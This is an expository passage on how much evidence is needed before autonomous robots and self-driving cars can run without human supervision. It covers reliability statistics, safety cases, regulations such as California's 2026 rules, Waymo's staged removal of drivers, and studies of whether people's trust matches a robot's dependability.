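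In the slides *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025), a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, argues that demonstration videos are not enough to show that a robot is ready for use. He estimates that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more for each additional nine. If "99.9 percent" refers to attempts, a robot would reach the last row of the table about twenty years after its first demonstration.

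This is a rule of thumb from one person's career, and learned controllers may improve much faster than the robots it describes. The complaint about videos is stronger. A company whose robot succeeds half the time needs about two takes to film a perfect attempt. An uncut recording of a whole shift is much better evidence because it includes any failures. It is still a demonstration if the company chose the day, the objects and the room. Viewers can also learn little about how long the robot can run unsupervised unless they know how often somebody off camera reset it or picked up what it dropped.

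### Comparing the records

The main records use different measures, and each leaves something out.

| Robots | Setting | Exposure | Measure | Result | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and military robots, to 2004 | Field studies | 13 studies | Mean time between failures | 6 to 20 hours | Varies with the criteria |
| RoboX, 2002 | Crowded exhibition | 13,313 hours, 3,315 km | Time between critical failures after the first weeks | 4.6 hours | Robots stuck too close to an object |
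| CoBots, over three years | University buildings | 1,280 hours, 1,006 km | Total distance | 1,006 km in 3,199 runs | Help the robots asked for |
| STRANDS, 2015 | Offices and care home | 1,499 hours, 67.7 km | Total system lifetime | 28 days at most | Pushes by people on site |
| Sobi, 2021 | Indoor patrol | 16 days, 66.6 km | Driving time | 5.5 hours per weekday | Planned interventions |
| PANS, an early self-driving car | Public roads | 6,000 miles | Share of driving done autonomously | 98.2% | Number of takeovers |

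The last row comes from *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*. If the 98.2 percent refers to distance, people drove PANS for 108 of its 6,000 miles. They might have done so in a single stretch through a difficult city, or in a thousand stretches of about a tenth of a mile. In the first case, PANS would have needed no help for most of the journey, while in the second, a person would have had to take over about every six miles. The 98.2 percent can't be compared with the STRANDS robot's 51 percent, which is the share of permitted time that robot spent on tasks.

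Hours are also hard to compare. The STRANDS robots averaged 46 metres per hour over their four deployments, because total system lifetime includes nights on the charging station. The CoBots averaged almost 800 metres per hour, about 17 times as far. A robot that gets stuck mainly when it moves will look far more reliable if its owner counts the hours it spends parked.

None of the results in the table depends on how severe the failures were. In the fifth week of Expo.02, the pavilion became so hot that laser scanners failed. The obstacle-avoidance software kept receiving the last scan from before the failure, so a robot detected a clear path and drove on until it hit something. Siegwart and colleagues report that no robot ever caused a dangerous situation, and that visitors typically provoked the collisions. The builders later added a check for frozen scans. But in a count of failures, a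 115-kilogram robot driving through a crowd with failed scanners counts the same as one that stops because its motor amplifier has burnt out.

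## How much evidence is needed to withdraw supervision

On safety grounds, the hospital's newer robot may work alone for 20 hours at a time if it has no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. This rate is still an assumption. Before the hospital withdraws the attendant, someone has to show that the robot meets that rate, and the obvious way is to run it under supervision and count its dangerous failures.

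### Counting failure-free hours

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A robot that has one every 10,000 hours still has a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 hours without one, so a clean record of that length means little. The hospital needs a record so long that a robot with an unacceptable rate would seldom achieve it. If "seldom" means at most 5 percent of the time, then

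$$e^{-\lambda t}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx 3\times 10{,}000=30{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence, in classical statistics, means that if the robot's failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 percent. The chance is at most 5 percent because a higher failure rate makes a test without failures less likely. This doesn't mean that the robot has a 95 percent probability of being safe enough. Calculating that probability also requires an opinion about the robot from before the test.

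One robot working day and night would take almost three and a half years to collect 30,000 hours. Twenty robots could do it in nine weeks if they were identical and worked in the same conditions. The STRANDS robots ran for a twentieth of the 30,000 hours in 2015. One dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours, and a second raises it to 63,000.

An adequate robot can also fail the test. A robot that averages exactly one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours has a 95 percent chance of at least one such failure during the 30,000 hours. To have a 90 percent chance of a clean record, it would need a true rate of about one in 284,000 hours, which is 28 times better than the hospital requires.

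The attendant also complicates the count, because when he intervenes, no one sees what the robot would have done. The same happens when test drivers take over from self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues add that drivers who supervise a self-driving car probably become worse at noticing its mistakes as the car improves. Interventions can therefore become rarer partly because the supervisor overlooks some mistakes.

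Even an honest count of failures can mislead if it doesn't separate them by type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing the two types. They found that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The hospital should likewise record whether its robot wrongly kept a medicine drawer shut or wrongly opened it.

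### Rates too low to test

The number of hours grows in proportion to the safety required.

| Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the figure in the last row as the usual limit for catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners. The limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

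Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is over a million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Test budgets for such systems seldom cover more than ten copies.

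Engineers can fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but the returns diminish because testing finds the frequent faults first. Each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failing on any one input from 98 percent to 0.08 percent. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for the ten-hour flight after 23 bugs were removed, but the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 hours to 74,364, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 hours to 1,054.

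The one exception is a system that has to respond only once a day. If engineers can simulate each response in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a test of 1.3 years. They point out that flight control computers take ten or more inputs a second. A robot reading its laser scanner also takes inputs too often for the exception to apply.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after seeing a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will last another t hours is

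$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Somebody who wants an even chance of a billion more hours has to watch a billion hours first. For a hospital the formula is more encouraging. To leave a robot for an eight-hour night at a 5 percent risk of failure, it needs 19 times eight, or 152, failure-free hours. At a 0.2 percent risk of a dangerous failure, it needs 3,992 hours without one. These figures are lower than 30,000 because they concern one more night, whereas the earlier test tries to establish the robot's long-run rate.

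The argument against relying on testing alone depends on how safe the robot has to be. Butler and Finelli call anything better than one failure in 10 million hours "ultrareliability", and testing alone is hopeless at that level. A limit of one failure in 10,000 hours is well within what they call moderate reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some robots could be acceptable without being perfect, because the people they replace also fail. For example, a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients.

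### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the classical formula to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse, a company must drive them 275 million miles (ln 20 divided by that rate) without a death. Showing that they are 20 percent better takes about 5 billion miles, because cars that good would still kill about 43 people during the test, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, and it takes a lot of data to tell two similar rates apart.

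Ten years later, such distances are now realistic. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reached 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026. But Waymo drove these miles after removing the drivers. In September 2020, when it was already carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody in the front seats, it had driven 74,000 driverless miles, about 1/3,700 of the distance in the RAND calculation. Nearly all of its 20 million miles with self-driving switched on were driven with a trained operator in the car.

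Companies can reach conclusions sooner by counting more common events, such as injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who found that over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. With 56.7 million miles of data, they could split the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because a car that avoids common crashes may still make rare, fatal mistakes that a human driver would not.

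### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The classical calculation leaves out everything known about a robot before the test. Engineers may have good reasons to expect the robot to be safe, for example because a simple, separately checked circuit cuts the power when anything touches the bumper. Bayesian statistics can include such reasons as a prior probability, but this normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has opinions that detailed. If an assessor fills the gaps with a convenient curve, the choice of curve may determine the result.

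Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extend to self-driving cars, requires much less from the assessor, who might state only 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at or below the design target. The method then uses the probability distribution least favourable to the robot among all those that fit this statement. If the test produced no failures, that distribution puts the remaining 10 percent just above the acceptable limit, because a much worse robot would probably have failed during the test, while one just over the limit could easily have completed it without failing.

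If no failures occur, and all the rates are small, their result simplifies to

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

where n is the distance or time required, p the highest acceptable rate, ε the design target, θ the prior confidence that the design meets its target, and c the confidence wanted at the end. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With a prior confidence of 90 percent, reaching 95 percent takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With a prior confidence of only 10 percent, it takes 476 million.

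The hospital can use the same formula. Here p is one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours and ε is one in a million.

| Prior confidence that the robot meets its target | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

An assessor who thinks the robot is as likely as not to meet its target still needs almost all of the classical 30,000 hours. The reduction comes from starting with 90 percent confidence, so that confidence needs a sound basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning and are simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

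Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of strong prior beliefs, particularly those based on a manufacturer's record. Suppose a manufacturer has built n earlier robots by the same method and all of them met their target. Starting from ignorance, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the manufacturer needs eight successes out of eight to justify a probability of 90 percent. Showing that each earlier robot had a failure rate below one in a million hours also takes 3 million hours of operation for that robot. That could be feasible for a model that thousands of hospitals already use, but not for a new company with two prototypes.

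If the assessor's only prior belief is about a target of one failure in a million hours, no amount of testing with this method will support a claim of a lower failure rate. Failures also increase the amount of testing required. If one death occurs and the company wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion.

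### What an update does to old evidence

All these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. Twenty robots working day and night collect about 14,600 hours a month, so if their manufacturer changes the software every month, no version will reach 30,000 hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test results support a reliability claim only for the version that produced them.

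The standard is this strict because a programmer who corrects the delivery robot's wheel counter might accidentally disable the check that stops it at the stairs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to be sure of a fix. Zhao and colleagues argue that even a long trend of improvement isn't enough, because the latest update, which is the one on the road, may be an exception to it.

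But discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if the change was small. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it still counts. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, B needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. B can need more miles than A did because the assessor had strong independent reasons to believe in A's design, but has only a comparison with A to go on for B. If the assessor had equally good reasons to believe in B's design, it would make sense to assess B directly.

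A new operating domain weakens old evidence in the same way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city through the winter and now faces its first summer. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios in this example provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving hardly helps, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

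In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) consider it too expensive for companies that update their cars often to repeat full road testing after every update. They propose that a company start with a well-supported expectation that the car will meet its safety target, then use operating data to become more confident. This is realistic, but it means the public takes part in the test. Koopman and Wagner accept this only for companies with a robust safety culture, which is also hard to measure.

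### Building a case from several kinds of evidence

Evaluators can split a claim that is impractical to test into smaller claims that they can test. Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one collision in 100,000 hours. Testing the whole robot would take 300,000 hours. But a collision happens only if the planner sends the robot towards a person and the emergency stop also fails. If the planner does this less than once in 100 hours, and the stop fails less than once in 1,000 times, the combined rate is below one in 100,000 hours. If no failures occur during testing, the planner needs 300 hours and the stop needs 3,000 trials, which technicians could stage with a dummy in a corridor.

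This saves 299,700 hours of running, but it depends on the two failures being independent. They aren't if the planner and the stop both rely on a scanner that can't detect a patient's dark blanket. The dummy also has to resemble the people the planner will endanger, and a new planner may endanger different people. The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), on robots for places such as radioactive sites, recommends a design that suits this kind of argument. A safety bag, which the paper calls a "governor", checks every learned component, and the most critical parts get the strongest verification.

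To find out which claims they need, engineers first write down the operating domain. For the delivery robot, it might be wards 1 to 8, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with dry floors and no more than ten people in a corridor. They then carry out a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the robot could hurt somebody there. Besides broken parts, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) includes functions that aren't good enough, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse as sources of harm. In the hospital, these might be a scanner that can't detect glass, a rule book that doesn't mention wheelchairs, and a nurse who hangs a coat over the camera.

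For each hazard, engineers decide how much they need to rely on the safety function that controls it. Many standards express this as an integrity level. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 at most one in 100 million. Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware from data on its components. For software they usually can't, so the level mainly determines how carefully developers have to work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at level 4, even though it states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

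For road vehicles, Salako and Muhammad describe how ISO 26262 sets the required integrity level from three ratings: how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well people could control it. The last rating matters a great deal when supervision ends. If an attendant can grab the delivery robot as it rolls towards the stairs, the hazard is partly controllable. Without the attendant, the same brake may need a higher integrity level.

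A safety case then connects the evidence to the decision. Its main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe to run unsupervised at night on wards 1 to 8. Claims about each hazard support this main claim, and test results, calculations and records support the claims about hazards. A critic can challenge any link, for instance by asking whether anybody tested the emergency stop on a wet floor. That is an advantage over a single score, but a well-organised argument can still rest on weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test makes an assessor more confident than either alone, though not dramatically.

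Removing supervision in stages limits the damage if the case is wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company first exposes few people to the risk and then more as failure-free operation accumulates. The hospital could begin with one robot on one ward and an attendant in the next room. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the robot could work alone for $t_0/19$ hours at a 5 percent risk of failure. That would allow two hours alone after 38 failure-free hours and an eight-hour night after 152.

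### How Waymo removed its drivers

Waymo is the best-documented example of staged withdrawal. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes three steps for a new place. People first drive the cars themselves. The cars then drive themselves with a trained operator who can take over. The operator leaves only when the company decides that the cars are ready for the conditions there.

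Waymo took years to withdraw supervision in the suburbs east of Phoenix. It started its first programme for selected riders there in 2017 and opened fully autonomous rides to the public in 2020 (Waymo, 2022). In early 2020, between 5 and 10 percent of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides had no driver, while the rest were still supervised. In March 2022, the company announced that it was removing drivers in San Francisco.

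Waymo moved faster in Dallas. In November 2025, it removed the human specialist from its cars in Miami and promised to do the same in Dallas and three other cities within weeks (*Safe, Routine, Ready*, 2025). Reuters reported that employees would ride first and the public in 2026. According to Waymo (2026), Dallas residents on an interest list could ride from February, and anyone could from 4 August. By then nearly 150,000 people had taken a ride. Waymo announced driverless trips for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 8 July 2026 and took its first public riders there in September, which brought it to 14 cities.

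Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, outline twelve criteria that the company applies before approving a release without a driver. For collision avoidance, it compares how the software and a model of a sober, attentive human driver handle simulated conflicts. For collision risk, it predicts crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares these rates with a human benchmark. The predictions are based on real crashes and simulations of what would have happened if an operator hadn't taken over. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and rare situations that could cause serious injuries.

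One criterion, "impeded progress", concerns cars that stop where they shouldn't. It separates stops, which the car can recover from, and strandings, which require somebody to fetch the car. Waymo sets target rates for both and considers whether a stopped car is near fast traffic or could cause a crash. Stopping may be safe in a hospital corridor but dangerous on the approach to a motorway.

Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, arguing that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They add that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number, so the final decision requires judgement. This position is candid and consistent with the limits of testing, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether a particular release passed. They can only look at crash records afterwards.

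Waymo no longer has a person watching each car, but its cars are still supervised. The company's fleet response team gives remote assistance when a car sends a request for help.

### What the rules ask for

A rule for unsupervised machines could require a measured failure rate, an argument that the machine is safe, or a process for its makers to follow. As of late 2026, the main rules rely on arguments and processes. None of the rules in the table requires a company to measure the whole machine's failure rate before removing supervision.

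| Rule | What it covers | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | A process, with calculated failure rates for safety functions |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | A process, with integrity requirements for safety functions |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | An argument |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the European Union | A process |
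| German Road Traffic Act | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | A process, with a human supervisor |
| California's 2026 regulations | Autonomous vehicles on the state's roads | An argument and a minimum mileage |

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, and ISO 13482 both begin with a risk assessment. The manufacturer identifies hazards, removes what it can by design and adds safety functions for the rest. These functions are commonly required to meet performance level d, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in 10 million. Engineers calculate the failure rate from components and circuit design, so it applies to the emergency stop, not the robot's behaviour as a whole. The hospital's robot is closer to the machines ISO 13482 covers, such as mobile servant robots, than to a factory arm.

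According to Waymo's 2020 paper, UL 4600 calls for a safety case with stated goals and evidence that the vehicle is "acceptably safe", but doesn't prescribe a design process. Two international rules for automated vehicles, UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, require the absence of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the vehicle's operating domain.

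California has the most explicit stages for withdrawing supervision. Under the rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that a car fails less than once in about 16,700 miles. Human drivers have about one death per 92 million miles. The required mileage can reveal a car that is plainly unfit, but other evidence is needed to show that a car is safe.

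That evidence goes into a safety case. The California DMV acknowledges that no overarching standard exists, so companies have to explain which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the case. They don't have to hand over all the evidence. The department can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech points out that the regulations don't define this term.

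Old evidence may not fit new conditions, so the rules also require a company to get a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A separate state body, the Public Utilities Commission, oversees passenger services. When Waymo expanded its operating domain, it asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to approve a new passenger safety plan.

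Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, but each must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor need not be in the vehicle.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, similarly requires manufacturers to assess risks and document how they dealt with them. An independent body must check certain safety components that use machine learning. Where relevant, a mobile machine with an autonomous mode must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive warnings and stop the machine from a distance. The machine must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. A hospital that wants to run its robot overnight with no helper on call would have to find out whether the function counts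 as active when nobody is at the screen.

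## Whether people's trust follows a robot's dependability

A robot's dependability determines how long people ought to leave it alone, but how long they actually do depends partly on how much they trust it. Psychologists have studied how well people's trust matches a robot's dependability.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help somebody achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A nurse who expects the delivery robot to complete 95 percent of its errands has calibrated trust if it completes about that many. If it completes only 80 percent, she trusts it too much and may misuse it by sending an urgent blood sample she should have carried herself. If it completes 99.9 percent, she trusts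 it too little and may carry samples it would have delivered, which Lee and See call disuse.

People also trust automation too much or too little outside hospitals. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew were aboard the whole time, so overtrust can make supervision useless even when people are present to supervise. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

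Trust can also be too coarse. Suppose the hospital has three robots that complete 99, 90 and 60 percent of their errands, and the nurses trust all three about equally. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They use "specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between a machine's functions and between one moment and another. A nurse with specific trust might let the robot drive to the ward alone but check the drawer label herself, and watch it more closely in the afternoon, when the corridors are busy. How long a robot may be left unsupervised also depends on its surroundings, so staff who decide this for themselves need specific trust.

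Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Reliance is closer to what Avizienis and colleagues call "accepted dependence". Nurses may trust a robot but not rely on it, because loading it takes longer than walking to the laboratory.

A readiness to trust machines doesn't necessarily lead to overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

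### How strongly performance affects trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of earlier studies. Of the 29 empirical studies of trust in robots that the team found, ten reported usable correlations and eleven reported usable differences between experimental groups. The table gives the average effects, with the number of studies in brackets.

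| What varied | Correlation with trust | Difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as its personality | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment, such as the task and the team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Characteristics of the people | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means the average person who saw the better robot trusted it more than about 76 percent of the people who saw the worse one did. Performance has the largest effect in both columns, which is consistent with the idea that trust follows dependability.

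The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The d of 0.71 comes from only two studies. A correlation of 0.34 means differences in performance account for about 12 percent of the variation in trust. The correlations also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The figure of −0.02 for people's characteristics combines one study that found almost no effect with another that found −0.88, and Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that these characteristics don't matter.

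Nearly all the studies also measured trust only once, by asking people after they had interacted with the robot. Even a perfect correlation between trust and performance wouldn't show that trust was calibrated. If everyone overestimated every robot's success rate by 30 percentage points, trust would follow performance exactly and still be far too high.

Distrust can also be justified. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a military robot sent to Iraq in 2007, which soldiers never used in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. They present this as an example of how hard it can be to trust robots, but if the malfunctions were real, the soldiers' low trust may have matched the robot's dependability.

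An updated meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), kept the three broad categories of robot, human and context, and found significant influences on trust in all three, including the human category, for which the first analysis had found little evidence. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* (2026), a review, still presents the first analysis's ranking of robot, environment and human factors as the foundational framework.

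### When a robot becomes less reliable

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave participants difficult driving tasks that forced them to use a robot's autonomous mode, and made the robot unreliable at different points in different runs. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. Drops early in a run led to different behaviour from drops in the middle or near the end.

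Desai and colleagues analysed which factors best explained trust and found that participants tied it more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This finding may not apply to a night nurse, who only loads parcels and so has few actions of her own to judge by. It is more worrying in the case of a remote helper, who might trust a robot more after a night of rescuing it skilfully, even though its need for those rescues counts against its dependability.

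*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) reports an experiment on automation more generally. Its 80 participants used a system that became more reliable during the session for one group and less reliable for the other, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each block of trials. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and neither group's trust changed significantly over time. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had little temporal specificity, meaning that it changed little as the system's reliability changed.

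A hospital robot whose motors are wearing out also gets worse gradually. If the staff react like the people in this experiment, they will be about as confident in it in its last month as in its first. The hospital should therefore use the failure log rather than the staff's confidence to decide when to shorten the robot's unsupervised time.

### Following a faulty robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers were mostly college students and didn't know the study's purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went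 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

While the volunteers completed a survey with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had used to enter, which had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform poorly.

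The result is striking, but the sample is small. If 13 people out of 13 follow a poor guide, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as about one in five, at 95 percent confidence. Following the robot also wasn't absurd, since it pointed to an exit, and a robot that can't find a conference room may still have the right fire plan. The researchers think people may have treated it as an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

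In further trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the researchers tried more obvious failures. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. These volunteers still followed it in the emergency. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

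The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. No robot always works perfectly, and a robot can show only the malfunctions it detects. Even a clear warning may not be enough, since volunteers followed a robot after hearing that it was broken.

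### Which failures reduce trust

Staff who can't see a robot's failure rate have to judge it by the failures they happen to witness. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the type of failure affects people's judgement. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted the rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, which gave a score from −5 to 5.

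Each participant first watched a video showing a failure, a failure followed by a success, or only a success. The table shows how the average score changed afterward.

| What the robot did | Change after the failure alone | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
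| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | — | +1.31 |

Participants were harder on a robot that fumbled or froze than on one that smoothly did the wrong thing. Of those who saw only the thermos video, 42 percent thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, because after the researchers corrected for running several tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance. But the pattern would be dangerous in a hospital. If nurses judge robots as these participants did, a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong medicine, which could kill a patient, may lose less of their trust than one that freezes with the right medicine and makes the patient wait.

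Higher stakes may change this. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025), a review, describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly but still trusted it significantly less after it made a medication error.

All of Violette and colleagues' participants then watched two successes. Afterwards, 95 percent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, including most of those who had first seen it fail. Betting on the robot isn't overtrust in itself, because somebody who starts with no opinion and sees one failure and two successes should give it a 60 percent chance of succeeding next time. The people who had seen only a failure in the first video also remained a little less confident than the rest, averaging 3.88 against 4.58.

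But leaving a robot alone for a night takes stronger evidence than betting two dollars on it. After two good nights, a hospital with no prior opinion of the robot could leave it alone for only about 50 minutes at a 5 percent risk of failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula. If the staff's trust recovers as quickly as the participants' did in this experiment, they will want to leave the robot alone overnight much too soon.

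### Ability and assessability

The people in these experiments had little chance to find out how dependable the robots were. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) treats being able to check a system's dependability as part of its trustworthiness. In this model, a trustworthy system needs ability, meaning that it dependably does what its makers intended, and assessability, meaning that people can check this and justify their confidence in it. The short wheel counter reduces the delivery robot's ability. The manufacturer would reduce its assessability by refusing to let anyone see the failure log, even if the log showed no failures.

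They based the model on a rapid literature review, a quicker and less strict form of systematic review. They gathered 112 works through a manual search and citation tracking, then used a language model to help pick 16 more from 343 database records. They found no agreed list of what makes an autonomous system trustworthy. Authors disagreed about what counts as an autonomous system, which aspects of autonomy matter, whose point of view to take and how critical the application is.

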